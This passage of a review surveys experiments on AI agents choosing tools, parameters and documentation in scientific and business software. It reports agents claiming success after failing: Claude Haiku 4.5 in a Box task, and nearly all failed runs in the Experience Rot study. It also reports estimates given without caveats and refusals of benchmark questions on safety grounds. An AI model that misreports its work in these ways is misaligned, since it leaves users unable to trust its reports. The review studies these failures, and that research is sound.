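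The 94 literature questions were all about radio astronomy, and the prompt stated the domain, so they hardly tested whether MAASAI picks the right document collection. The paper also doesn't count wrong collections or wrong tools. Astronomers rated 59 of the answers and gave an average of 3.69, close to GPT-5.5's 3.56 for the full set. On individual answers, however, the astronomers' ratings for scientific correctness agreed with each other no better than chance, and GPT-5.5's ratings agreed only weakly with theirs. Most pairs of astronomers were within one point of each other, but the scores are too unreliable to identify the wrong answers.

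### Programs that ran and were still wrong

Hammad and Nojiri ran each of their five tasks ten times with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and all 50 programs worked at the first attempt. For three tasks, the model chose the same helpers in every run. For the other two, any two runs shared about 95 and 97 per cent of their helpers on average. They point out that this consistency doesn't show that the helpers were the right ones.

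The task with the most errors involved top quarks. The card asked for a plot of the reconstructed top quark's mass with an axis from 100 to 250 GeV, a unit of energy that physicists use for particle masses. In nine of the ten runs, the program also threw away every event outside that range, which left 1,205 events. The tenth run kept those events and ended with 1,777, though its program had a different fault that left the mass plot empty. A user who ran the analysis several times and trusted the majority would have picked the wrong event count. In eight runs, the program also measured the distance from a lepton, such as an electron, to the wrong b jet, which is a spray of particles from a bottom quark. The card asked for the closest b jet, but the program used the one with the most momentum. This second mistake is best seen as a parameter error, because the program did the right calculation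 on the wrong object.

A larger model didn't help. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen added the mass cut in all ten runs and used the wrong jet in eight. The automatic review did little better:

| Error | Programs with it | Tracer showed it | Critique caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested mass cut | 9 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Wrong b jet | 8 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Wrong angle, in a Higgs boson task | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

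The tracer probably missed the mass cut because it works through the card item by item, and an unrequested cut isn't on the card. This is a serious gap in a system meant to reveal hidden assumptions. The wrong jet is a different kind of failure, because the information was available and the critique model overlooked it.

Hammad and Nojiri then rewrote the card, and the larger model made none of these errors in ten runs. Part of that improvement came from changing the task, because the new card required the mass range cut that had previously counted as an error. The b-jet result is better evidence that clear instructions work, because there the new card only defined the closest jet more explicitly. The smaller model also stopped making both errors, but it now used the wrong muon selection threshold in all ten runs, which the critique caught nine times.

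Asking the user before writing any code could prevent some of these mistakes, but only if the questions are good. A version of the oracle limited to three questions per run produced 208 questions over 70 runs. Of these, 47 concerned choices the card had left open and 143 concerned choices it had already settled. A scientist asked so many unnecessary questions may well start to skip them.

These counts come from a handful of tasks that the developers wrote themselves, so the rates won't carry over to other analyses. But they show that a result can be wrong even when the code runs without errors, the model consistently chooses the same functions, or repeated runs agree.

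### Evidence from daily use

A search found no evaluations of these four systems by their users or by independent groups. In *chatbots can assist experimenters*, a note on CALMS from the facility itself, Savage (2025) suggests that the system could be useful at other facilities but gives no record of its use. Riggi and colleagues acknowledge that MAASAI has had only a limited number of users.

The closest thing to evidence from routine use comes from a later system at the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's X-ray facility. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which connects a model to nine data sources, including logbooks, maintenance requests, staff chat and live instrument readings. The team includes two of the CALMS developers. During a two-month deployment, staff asked the system about eight questions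 a day, nearly 500 in total.

The scores come from a separate set of 50 questions, which GPT-5.4 wrote from the facility's own documents. The full system's answers contained 70.3 per cent of the essential facts, compared with 63.8 per cent for a plain keyword search. With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance. The test covered only six of the nine sources and did not score the tools that read live data.

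On the choice of source, about 73 per cent of the documents the system cited were among those supporting the reference answer. The other 27 per cent are not all errors, because each reference answer rests on only two or three passages and other documents may also be relevant.

Developers could get much better evidence from the questions that staff actually ask. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that facilities keep a searchable log of every tool call, with its arguments and result. If staff marked a random sample of those calls as right or wrong, a facility could estimate how often its system uses the wrong tool or source in daily work.

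## Experiments that give or withhold documentation

Tests of whole systems rarely show which component made the difference, but ablation, which removes a component and repeats the test, can. For errors in a program's settings, the natural component to remove is the documentation, because a model that doesn't know what the parameters mean has to guess.

Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, ran such an experiment with CMBAgent, an open-source system for cosmology in which several agents share the work. The tasks used CAMB, a standard program for studying the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. CAMB takes physical quantities, such as the universe's expansion rate and matter density, and calculates a power spectrum, a curve showing how strongly the radiation should vary at each angular scale. Mistakes are hard to see because wrong inputs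 also give a smooth, reasonable-looking curve.

### Fourteen tasks, three systems

The 14 tasks come from the CMBAgent developers' own benchmark. Six need a single call to CAMB. The others bring in gravitational waves, use a different module of the program or combine several outputs. The hardest ask how well astronomers could remove the distortion that the gravity of intervening matter adds to the radiation, a correction called delensing. Each of three systems tried each task ten times, which makes 420 runs:

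- GPT-4o-mini alone wrote a complete program in one reply and had no chance to fix it.
- CMBAgent without documentation could write code, run it and revise it for up to 50 rounds.
- CMBAgent with documentation also had an agent that knew CAMB's manual.

Rawat and Flek describe that last agent as a retrieval component. But Xu, Sarkar and colleagues, who built CMBAgent, write in *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents* (2025) that the agent has the entire CAMB documentation in its standing instructions. The experiment therefore measures what a model gains from having the manual, not whether it can find the right page. In the ABCA4 example, by contrast, the search returned a table of fields without the rule about genome versions.

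### Scoring a run

The execution score is 1 if the run produced a file with at least two columns of numbers that covers at least 95 per cent of the reference curve's range and has at least 95 per cent as many points as the curve. Otherwise it is 0. The score does not measure whether the numbers are right.

For the parameter score, a program reads the settings from the generated code without running it. For each parameter p in the reference solution, it calculates a relative error:

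e(p) = min(|agent's value − reference value| / |reference value|, 1)

An omitted parameter has an error of 1, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The score is then

parameter score = 1 − Σ w(p) · e(p) / Σ w(p)

The weight w is 2 for the five quantities that affect the whole curve, 1.5 for the curvature of space and the behaviour of dark energy, and 1 for three quantities with more local effects.

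The numerical score compares the agent's curve, ŷ, with the reference curve, y, and combines three measures, each of which counts as 0 if it turns out negative:

amplitude = 1 − root-mean-square error / (max y − min y)

percentage = 1 − average of |ŷ − y| / ((|ŷ| + |y|) / 2)

concordance = 2 Cov(ŷ, y) / (Var ŷ + Var y + (mean ŷ − mean y)²)

numerical score = 0.2 × amplitude + 0.3 × percentage + 0.5 × concordance

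Concordance has the largest weight because it falls if the curve has the wrong shape, the wrong scale or the wrong average. The final score is the parameter score times the numerical score, or 0 if the execution score is 0. Rawat and Flek also sort every run into one of four classes:

| Class | Execution | Parameter score | Numerical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: code failure | 0 | any | any |
| B: wrong parameters | 1 | below 0.5 | any |
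| C: wrong computation | 1 | 0.5 or more | below 0.5 |
| D: correct | 1 | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more |

The 0.5 threshold for parameters is lenient. Suppose the reference solution sets the five main quantities and two minor ones, with a total weight of 12. A program that leaves out the expansion rate still scores 1 − 2/12 = 0.83. A program that sets the rate to 73 instead of 67, roughly the values from two rival measurements, scores 0.985. Class B therefore contains only runs with badly wrong settings, and some parameter errors end up in class C or even D.

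### What the documentation added

| System | Execution score | Final score | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.09 | about 0 | Code failure (91% of runs) |
| CMBAgent without documentation | 0.62 | 0.15 | Wrong computation (47%) |
| CMBAgent with documentation | 0.96 | 0.85 | Correct |

The ability to run and repair code accounted for only the first step, from about 0 to 0.15. It turned most crashes into output, but the output was usually wrong. Without documentation, 62 per cent of runs produced a valid file and 47 per cent of all runs were class C, so about three quarters of the valid files contained a badly wrong curve. Documentation accounted for the step from 0.15 to 0.85. The parameter score also rose, from 0.54 to 0.95.

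Without documentation, the agent scored below 0.30 on every task but one. The exception, on which it scored 0.63, used a calling convention common enough for the model to know already.

The comparison may not completely isolate the effect of documentation. Rawat and Flek conclude that all three systems used GPT-4o-mini, but they describe both versions of CMBAgent as running in their default configuration. CMBAgent's developers use different models for different agents, such as GPT-4o for planning and o3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro for coding (Bolliet, Zubeldia and colleagues, 2025, *Born at Cambridge, Powered by AG2*). If the documentation agent ran on a stronger model than the agent it replaced, some of the gain would be due to the model.

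### Two failures with the manual at hand

With documentation, CMBAgent averaged 0.85 over 14 tasks. It scored 0.09 on Task 10 and 0.02 on Task 14, which implies an average of about 0.98 on the other twelve.

In Task 10, most runs left out the setting `raw_cl=True`, which stops CAMB from multiplying each value of a power spectrum by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, where ℓ is the number that labels the angular scale. At ℓ = 1,000 this factor is about 160,000, which fits the error of roughly 100,000 that Rawat and Flek found. Leaving out the setting is a parameter error, but the parameter score doesn't include it because it covers only physical quantities. All ten runs also omitted the gravitational-wave part of the signal.

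An automatic check for unit errors would miss it too. Rawat and Flek flag a run as a probable unit error if its concordance is above 0.8 and its amplitude score is below 0.7, which should mean the curve has the right shape but the wrong height. But a curve that is k times the reference has a concordance of at most 2k/(1 + k²), which is exactly 0.8 when k = 2. The check can therefore only catch curves that are less than twice as high as the reference, not one that is 100,000 times too high.

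In Task 14, the agent correctly calculated the efficiency of delensing at every angular scale and then replaced the whole curve with its average. A flat line has no covariance with the reference, so its concordance is 0. That alone would cap the final score at 0.5. The agent scored 0.02, which suggests that the averaged values were also far from the reference in size.

Rawat and Flek trace both failures to how the agent built its output, because the manual doesn't prescribe units or post-processing for these quantities. A manual can explain what `raw_cl` does, but whether a task needs raw values depends on the scientist who asked. More documentation wouldn't have settled that question, though a clearer request might have, as it did with the b jets in Hammad and Nojiri's particle physics workflow.

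### Four open-ended analyses

Rawat and Flek also ran CMBAgent's planning mode five times on each of four research problems. They didn't vary the documentation in these runs, so the results show how the system fails on longer tasks, but not what a manual adds. For each quantity with a published value, the score is 1 − |estimate − published value| / 3σ, with a minimum of 0, where σ is the published uncertainty.

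| Data | Score | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to supernovae | 0.97 | Reported an expansion rate that these data can't measure |
| Rotation of the galaxy NGC 3198 | 0.05 | Estimates of the dark matter's mass differed by a factor of about 800 between runs |
| Masses and radii of exoplanets | 0.73 | Runs disagreed on the mass at which the relation changes |
| Galaxies that act as gravitational lenses | 0.00 | Four runs produced nothing and the fifth was biased |

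No run warned the user about any of these problems. One run on NGC 3198 noted that the contours on its plot were elongated, a sign that the data couldn't separate the two unknowns, but it still reported its estimates without a caveat.

Rawat and Flek count the expansion rate in the supernova result as an unauthorised addition, although their prompt asked for a fit with that parameter. They attribute the reported value to the range of 50 to 90 that the agent allowed, but one run gave 69.99 ± 0.34, and a range that wide can't produce so small an uncertainty. The value more likely reflects an expansion rate that someone had already assumed when calculating the distances in the file. Rawat and Flek are right that a careful analyst would have added a warning, since without one a reader would see only a very precise measurement.

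### Do stronger models still need a manual?

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models know far more about scientific software. The best evidence on a stronger model comes from CMBAgent's developers. Xu and colleagues ran 14 CAMB problems ten times each and compared the documentation agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without the manual. On the last three problems, all three models without the manual failed systematically, while the documentation agent did much better. The manual therefore still helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on these problems. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the best models of late 2026, and neither CAMB study reports results for a model released that year.

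Documentation helped much less in tests of newer models on business software. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in working copies of the messaging service Slack, the file store Box, the project tracker Linear and Google Calendar. The models wrote code that sent requests to each service. A program then compared the service's contents before and after, and gave a score of zero if anything had changed that the task hadn't called for. Each model worked without documentation, with the manual for the relevant service, and with the manuals for all four.

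Giving models the right documentation raised the share of tasks they completed by 7.0 percentage points. A second score, which gives more weight to tasks with many required changes, rose by only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. The clearest gains were on tasks using a new interface that lets programs manage Hubs, Box's feature for organising shared content. Box released the interface in July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. Documentation raised scores on Hub tasks by 19.0 points, compared with 3.4 on other Box tasks. The two strongest models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Devstral 2512, gained about 31 points on Hub tasks and lost one or two on the rest.

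In one of these tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to build a hub. Without the manual, it tried to use Collections, an older Box feature, got empty responses and then reported success. With the manual, it called the Hub functions and finished the task. It chose the wrong tool in the first attempt because it relied on an interface it already knew.

A language model classified the errors in 4,032 runs. With the manual, agents chose the wrong function in only 0.5 per cent of runs, but no run with this mistake succeeded, with or without documentation. Runtime errors were much more common, and agents with documentation recovered from 55 per cent of them, probably because runtime errors produce a message.

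Documentation could also lower scores. With Linear's own documentation, scores on Linear tasks rose by only 1.7 points, but with all four manuals they fell by 4.0 points on average and by 14.9 for GPT-OSS-120B. Calendar's own documentation lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score on Calendar tasks by 11.9 points.

### When the manual points to the wrong method

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested two models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is business software again: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development and ERPNext for company records. The agents worked through a command line and could search a folder containing the official documentation. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

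| Model and condition | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All 729 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 without documentation | 73.6 | 76.5 | 67.6 | 72.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with documentation | 67.3 | 79.1 | 72.3 | 71.8 |
| Opus 4.6 without documentation | 79.1 | 80.2 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| Opus 4.6 with documentation | 81.2 | 78.7 | 76.3 | 79.2 |

Overall, documentation made almost no difference. Each single-platform score has a standard error of two to three points, so Sonnet's gain on ERPNext could easily be chance, and its loss on ServiceNow is only somewhat more convincing. Two individual tasks are more informative than the averages.

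In the first, Sonnet had to order a laptop with particular software installed from ServiceNow's catalogue. Without documentation, it tried a few requests, recovered from two formatting errors and found a function called `order_now`, which takes the item and its options in one call. It placed the correct order in seven calls. With documentation, it made 19 calls, 12 of them to search and read the manual. The page it found described adding the item to a cart and then checking out. Sonnet did this and got a valid order number, but the cart had dropped the software options. The page was accurate but did not mention `order_now`. The prompt had also told Sonnet always to consult the documentation first, so it never started with the trial and error that had worked.

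By contrast, documentation helped in the second task, which was in ERPNext. Sonnet had to let a customer receive invoices without a sales order. The relevant setting, `so_required`, works opposite to its name, so a value of 1 means that no sales order is necessary. Without documentation, Sonnet saw a 0, took it to mean "not required" and left it unchanged. The manual didn't name the setting, but its description of the feature led Sonnet to look up the field's full label and set the value to 1.

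Bechard and colleagues suggest that ERPNext's manual helped because each page covers one kind of record and how to create it, while ServiceNow's manual mostly describes the web interface and lists every function without recommending one. They add that the models may already have learned a lot about ServiceNow and GitLab in training, and that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Documentation probably mattered more for CAMB than for ServiceNow because models had fewer other ways to learn the interface. A model that already knows an interface gains little from its manual, and one that doesn't can often learn by trial and error if wrong requests produce errors, as many of ServiceNow's did. CAMB returned a curve without an error whether or not the call included `raw_cl=True`, so trial and error couldn't show which call was right. Many scientific programs behave the same way,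 so the small effects of documentation in business software are a poor guide to its effects in scientific software.

### When the model has to ask

The CAMB experiment always supplied the manual. A model with access to many programs has to choose which documentation page to request, and it can choose the wrong one. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi, 2025) studied this with software that scientists use every day, including the Python libraries pandas, NumPy and scikit-learn. Its tool, DSChecker, asks a model to check whether a short piece of code uses a library correctly and to fix it if not. The test set had 38 faulty pieces of code and a corrected version of each.

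One example uses `SimpleImputer`, a scikit-learn function that can fill gaps in a table with the average of each column. Its documentation includes a warning that it drops any column with no values unless the user chooses another strategy. The example table has two columns and the second is empty, so the function drops it and the next line crashes when it tries to read that column. If the table had a third column, the same code would have read that one instead and raised no error.

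Galappaththi and colleagues first supplied exactly the right information, namely the one relevant warning from the documentation, where there was one, and a description of the data. In a separate test, the model had to request documentation and data descriptions itself. The table gives the F1 scores for finding the faults, in per cent:

| Model | Code only | Relevant information supplied | Model requests information |
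|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.4 | 61.2 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.4 | 38.7 | not tested |

GPT-4o and Llama did better when they were given the right information. When they had to ask for it, GPT-4o did no better than with the code alone, and Llama did clearly worse. Only 26 of GPT-4o's 111 documentation requests, and 15 of Llama's 111, were for the function that might have been misused. Not all the other requests were mistakes, since a typical piece of code called six functions and the model couldn't know in advance which one mattered. The requests also returned a function's full documentation instead of the single relevant sentence, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from poor choices and how much from longer text.

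GPT-4o-mini did worse even with the right information. Given the warning about `SimpleImputer`, it claimed that the function doesn't accept whole tables, which is false. CAMB's manual may have helped the CMBAgent runs so much because it supplied names and settings that the model could copy into its code. In DSChecker, the model has the harder task of judging whether a general rule applies to a particular dataset. All three models in this test are from 2024, and newer ones would probably choose and read the pages better.

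### When experience replaces the manual

Agents can also write their own documentation. Bechard and colleagues let Sonnet 4.6 keep notes on what had worked, and its success rate rose by 5.3 points on ERPNext, 3.4 on ServiceNow and 1.6 on GitLab. Its ERPNext notes covered the misleading `so_required` setting. But notes stop being useful when the tool changes.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a tool changes without warning. It used a simulated calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. The services accepted outdated requests without an error. An agent completed a task on one version, then got a similar task on either the same version or the other. Some changes were visible in the tool description, such as renaming the participants field from `attendees` to `guests`. Others left the description the same but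 changed what a number meant, so that priority 4 became the highest instead of the lowest. Chromosome positions pose the same problem, because the same number can refer to different places in GRCh37 and GRCh38.

The experiment covered six models and more than 12,000 runs. When the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, agents with no experience succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks, agents with valid experience in 100 per cent, and agents with outdated experience in 23 per cent. When complete documentation was always one search away, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of tasks, but agents with outdated experience in only 26 to 49 per cent, depending on the kind of change. At most 6 per cent of the experienced agents searched the documentation before acting. Experienced agents also sent `attendees` when the tool description they were given listed `guests`.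 With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a message that the task was done.

The remedies worked to very different degrees. All the figures below are for agents with outdated experience:

| Remedy | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service had changed | 50% | not reported |
| Instruction in the standing prompt to read the documentation | 29% | not reported |
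| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Telling agents to read the manual worked almost perfectly when the instruction came with the request, but only if the manual contained the answer. The same instruction did harm in the standing prompt, because agents followed it on the earlier task and ignored it on the later one. Checking the result helped in both conditions but more than doubled the number of model calls. Success rose from 45 to 79 per cent when the service automatically returned the stored record after every change.

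These services were small and artificial, and all the tasks involved creating or changing records. A search of a scientific database stores nothing that an agent could check afterwards, so the remedy would have to be different. In the ABCA4 case, the agent could check that the records it received are for variants in ABCA4. Records from the wrong genome version would fail that check, whatever the documentation or the agent's notes had led it to expect.

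## Experiments on choosing from a large tool library

In the documentation experiments, the agent already knew which program to use. An agent with hundreds of programs has to choose one first. Its search may miss the right program, it may shortlist the right program but pick another, or the library may not contain a suitable one. A large library is useful only if its tools improve the agent's answers despite these risks.

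### Do tools help at all?

ToolUniverse, the library behind the audit of silent failures, held more than 2,700 scientific tools in July 2026. An agent can search it by keyword, by comparing embeddings, or by having a language model read the tool descriptions. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolUniverse*, tested it with two coding agents on 60 questions about the contents of biological databases and 70 about DNA and protein sequences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

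| Agent | Database questions, no library | With library | Sequence questions, no library | With library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.7 | 78.3 | 94.3 | 99.5 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 96.2 |

Claude Code answered 13 more of the 60 database questions correctly with the library than without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The gains on sequence questions were smaller, probably because a coding agent can write a short program to translate or search a sequence.

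Gao and colleagues attribute the gains to the library, since each pair of agents shared the same model. But in the Codex test, only the agent with the library received an instruction on using tools, so part of its gain may come from that instruction. Claude also refused some questions on safety grounds, and refusals counted as wrong answers. If Claude refused less often with the library, part of its gain would come from having fewer refusals. Gao and colleagues scored only the answers, not the choice of tools.

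Both agents with the library also beat the reported scores of Biomni, an agent built for biomedical research, which answered 74.4 per cent of the database questions and 81.9 per cent of the sequence questions correctly. Codex beat those scores without the library too, so the comparison is stronger evidence of GPT-5.5's ability than of ToolUniverse's usefulness.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, ran a broader test on 1,078 chemistry tasks, such as designing molecules, planning syntheses and calculating energies. Agents had 75 specialised tools, divided among seven environments, and general tools for running Python code and handling files. A program graded each result from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues then reran all 14 models with every tool call disabled. Five of the 14 show the pattern:

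| Model | With tools | Without tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.545 | 0.239 | 0.306 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.540 | 0.212 | 0.328 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.404 | 0.129 | 0.275 |
| Ling-3.0-Flash | 0.380 | 0.183 | 0.197 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.302 | 0.148 | 0.154 |

Every model scored higher with tools, and the stronger models generally improved more. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the lowest score of the 14 models without tools but outscored five of them when all had tools, so skill with tools is partly separate from knowledge of chemistry.

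Some tasks were impossible without tools. In 50, the agent had to find the best reaction conditions by running simulated experiments, and untested conditions scored zero. Another 20 required output files from a simulation. Even if GLM-5.3 scored zero on all 70 without tools, those tasks would account for only about 0.026 of its 0.306 gain. However, the test removed Python along with the chemistry software, so it doesn't measure how much the specialised tools added beyond ordinary code.

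The best agent still earned only about half the available credit, and many of its failures came after the software had run without errors. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, for example, calculated the energy barrier of a reaction involving a negatively charged molecule. It chose a suitable method but a set of mathematical functions too compact to describe the extra electron. All six calculations finished, but the agent reported a wrong barrier of −14.0 kcal/mol. A better choice of tool would not have prevented this parameter error.

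### Does a shortlist help?

Biomni has 150 specialised tools, 59 databases and 105 software packages. Before it plans an analysis, a language model selects the ones that look relevant. Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026), in *HEUREKABENCH*, switched this retriever off and compared the results on 12 questions about gene activity in single cells. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 against published findings, and each figure is an average over three runs:

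| Model running Biomni | With retriever | Without | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.15 ± 0.09 | 1.56 ± 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.92 ± 0.13 | 1.80 ± 0.07 | 0.12 |

Panigrahi and colleagues describe the drop as significant for both models, but only the first clearly exceeds the noise. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of a difference between two averages of three runs is

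√((s₁² + s₂²) / 3)

This gives 0.14 for GPT-OSS and 0.09 for Qwen. The GPT-OSS drop is more than four times its standard error. The Qwen drop is only 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be chance. Showing a model the whole library scores zero on the bits-over-random measure, yet Qwen seems to have lost little or nothing from it.

Even the GPT-OSS result is narrow, because the ± figures capture only variation between runs, and another 12 questions might give a different result. These 12 also have weaker reference answers than the rest of the benchmark. For the main set, reviewers kept only findings they could reproduce by running code. They could not reproduce the findings behind these 12, because the model that wrote the code had invented uses of specialised tools or made up the tools' output.

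### Searching with the question itself

A larger experiment compared several ways of choosing tools. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SciToolAgent-Evo*, built OpenSciToolBench, a set of 900 questions in biology, chemistry and materials science that draw on about 500 tools. The questions have four levels:

- Level 1 needs one or two tools and names them or hints at them clearly.
- Level 2 needs two to four tools to look up, calculate or compare properties.
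- Level 3 needs three to six tools to find a candidate that meets several conditions.
- Level 4 needs five to ten tools and starts from an open research goal.

Tang and colleagues gave agents full descriptions of half the tools and only minimal information about the other half. They used 539 questions for training and 361 for testing. Their main measure, tool accuracy, compares the agent's chain of tools with a reference chain.

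One method was plain tool retrieval, which the paper labels "RAG". The model then builds a chain from the shortlist. Another was step-by-step prompting, in which the model reasons through the two halves of the library before settling on a chain. The table also includes Tang and colleagues' own system, SciToolAgent-Evo. All figures are tool accuracy in per cent:

| Level | GPT-5.4-mini: retrieval | Step by step | SciToolAgent-Evo | Gemini-3-flash: retrieval | Step by step | SciToolAgent-Evo |
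|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8 | 75.2 | 85.7 | 65.7 | 57.1 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 57.9 | 66.3 | 76.8 | 47.4 | 43.2 | 82.1 |
| 3 | 31.8 | 38.8 | 58.8 | 26.3 | 30.6 | 68.2 |
| 4 | 19.7 | 28.3 | 36.8 | 17.1 | 26.3 | 35.5 |
| All | 45.7 | 54.4 | 66.8 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 69.5 |

With GPT-5.4-mini, retrieval did worse than step-by-step prompting at every difficulty level. With Gemini-3-flash, the two methods had almost equal overall scores because retrieval did better on the easier questions and worse on the harder ones. More than half of the test questions are at levels 1 and 2, and with a harder mix retrieval would have scored lower with Gemini as well.

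Retrieval probably does worse on harder questions because their wording differs so much from the tool descriptions. A level 1 question roughly describes what its tool does. One level 4 question asks whether a new DNA sequence would work as a regulatory element in mammalian cells. Its reference chain has ten tools, including one that finds the longest stretch that could code for a protein and another that predicts whether that protein would dissolve. The question mentions these steps, but a single search on the whole text has to match all ten tools at once. Zhang's finding that completeness falls steeply as requests need more tools is consistent with this.

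### Describing the missing tool

SciToolAgent-Evo has the agent describe the tools it needs before it searches for them. It first checks whether it has stored a chain of tools that solved a similar question, and if so, it reuses the chain. Otherwise it estimates how many tools and substances the question involves, and it plans simple questions step by step. For harder ones it follows these steps:

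1. The model works backwards from the result it needs and writes a list of requests. Each describes one operation in at most 15 words, without naming particular substances or values.
2. A search program finds the closest tools to each request among the fully described half of the library, and a second model ranks them.
3. A decision rule, which adjusts to past successes and failures, either accepts the best match or searches the half with minimal descriptions.
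4. The system runs the finished chain. If a chain that includes a poorly described tool succeeds, the system writes a fuller description of that tool and keeps it for later questions.

One level 2 question asks whether, among propionamide, methane, ethane and butane, the molecule with an amide bond also has the most heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen). An agent might request a tool that converts a chemical name into a structure, one that counts amide bonds and one that counts heavy atoms. These match the reference chain, `NameToSMILES`, `GetAmideBondsNum` and `GetHeavyAtomsNum`. The agent would not request a tool to compare the molecules, because the model can do that once it has the counts.

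Tang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to see what each contributed, using GPT-5.4-mini:

| Version | Tool accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 67.2 |
| Splits the question into smaller ones instead of writing requests | 65.4 |
| Rewrites the question before searching | 58.7 |
| Writes no requests | 56.2 |
| Has no practice on the training questions | 52.4 |

Writing requests raised accuracy by 11 points overall and by 17 on level 3. But splitting the question into smaller ones did nearly as well, so most of the gain seems to come from running a separate search for each need rather than from the exact wording of the requests. Developers could try separate searches with any retriever.

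Before the test, the system practised on the 539 training questions, which came from the same process as the test questions. It stored 268 chains and learned to use 76 of the poorly described tools. Without that practice (last row), it scored 52.4 per cent, slightly below the 54.4 per cent for step-by-step prompting. The descriptions of the other methods include no such practice, so the system's lead of 12 to 29 points over step-by-step prompting mostly reflects the benefit of practice with a particular library. A laboratory that asks similar questions every week could get that benefit, but one whose questions keep changing would get less.

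The strongest competing method was Reflexion, in which the model reviews a failed attempt and tries again. With Gemini-3-flash it reached 62.3 per cent overall and 34.2 per cent on level 4, only one question behind SciToolAgent-Evo at that level. But retrying takes many more tokens (pieces of text). With GPT-5.4-mini, Reflexion used about 150,000 per question, compared with 22,000 for SciToolAgent-Evo.

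GPT-5.1 wrote the benchmark's questions and reference chains, and another model and human reviewers then filtered them, but some of the published examples are still flawed. One asks for the molecule with the highest asphericity among those that meet conditions 2 to 4, even though condition 4 already requires the highest asphericity. The level 4 example about DNA begins by generating a random sequence, so the correct answer changes with each run. Tool accuracy is the safer measure for such questions, although it accepts only one reference chain.

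### Looking at the right tool and picking another

Even when the right tool is on the shortlist, a model may pick the wrong one, perhaps because it overlooked the right one among many others. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) tested this explanation by measuring attention, the weights that a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. Chen tested three small open models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a general benchmark of tool calls. Chen calculated how likely each model was to produce each tool's name and took the most likely one as its choice, rather than letting the model write freely.

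The models chose the wrong tool in 198 of 900 attempts. In 80 per cent of these errors, they had attended more to the correct tool's description than to any other, compared with 21 per cent expected by chance.

Chen then tried to repair the failures. Some repairs changed the prompt, by moving the correct tool to the top of the list or including it twice. Others changed the calculation inside the model. The main one increased attention to the correct tool's description. A model exponentiates its attention scores to get weights, so adding 8 to a score multiplies that text's weight relative to the others by e⁸, or about 3,000. A second repair, steering, pushed the model's internal state towards the correct tool, and a third directly raised the probability of the tool's name.

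| Repair | Failures fixed (%) | Correct choices broken (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0 |
| Correct tool listed first | 18.2 | 5.1 | 78.0 |
| Correct tool listed twice | 16.7 | 4.1 | 78.4 |
| More attention to the correct tool | 90.9 | 2.7 | 95.9 |
| Steering towards the correct tool | 90.9 | 1.9 | 96.6 |
| Higher probability for the correct name | 59.1 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

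Chen concludes that the error arises late, when the model turns what it has attended to into a choice. The attention measurement and a further test support this. In that test, the boost worked best in the last quarter of the model's layers and did harm in the first half.

The repairs are limited evidence about why models choose the wrong tool. All of them require knowing the correct tool, and the internal ones push the model very hard towards it. Boosting a wrong tool in the same way made models choose that tool, so the experiment shows that a strong enough push changes the choice, but not why the model chose wrongly without it. Moving a description up the list is a much gentler change, so comparing prompt repairs with internal repairs isn't a fair test of where the problem lies.

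Chen also points out that extra attention and steering fixed largely the same failures, with an overlap of 0.87 (the number fixed by both divided by the number fixed by either). But two repairs that each fix 90.9 per cent of failures would overlap by about 0.83 by chance alone. Chen acknowledges that part of the overlap is automatic, and this calculation suggests that nearly all of it is.

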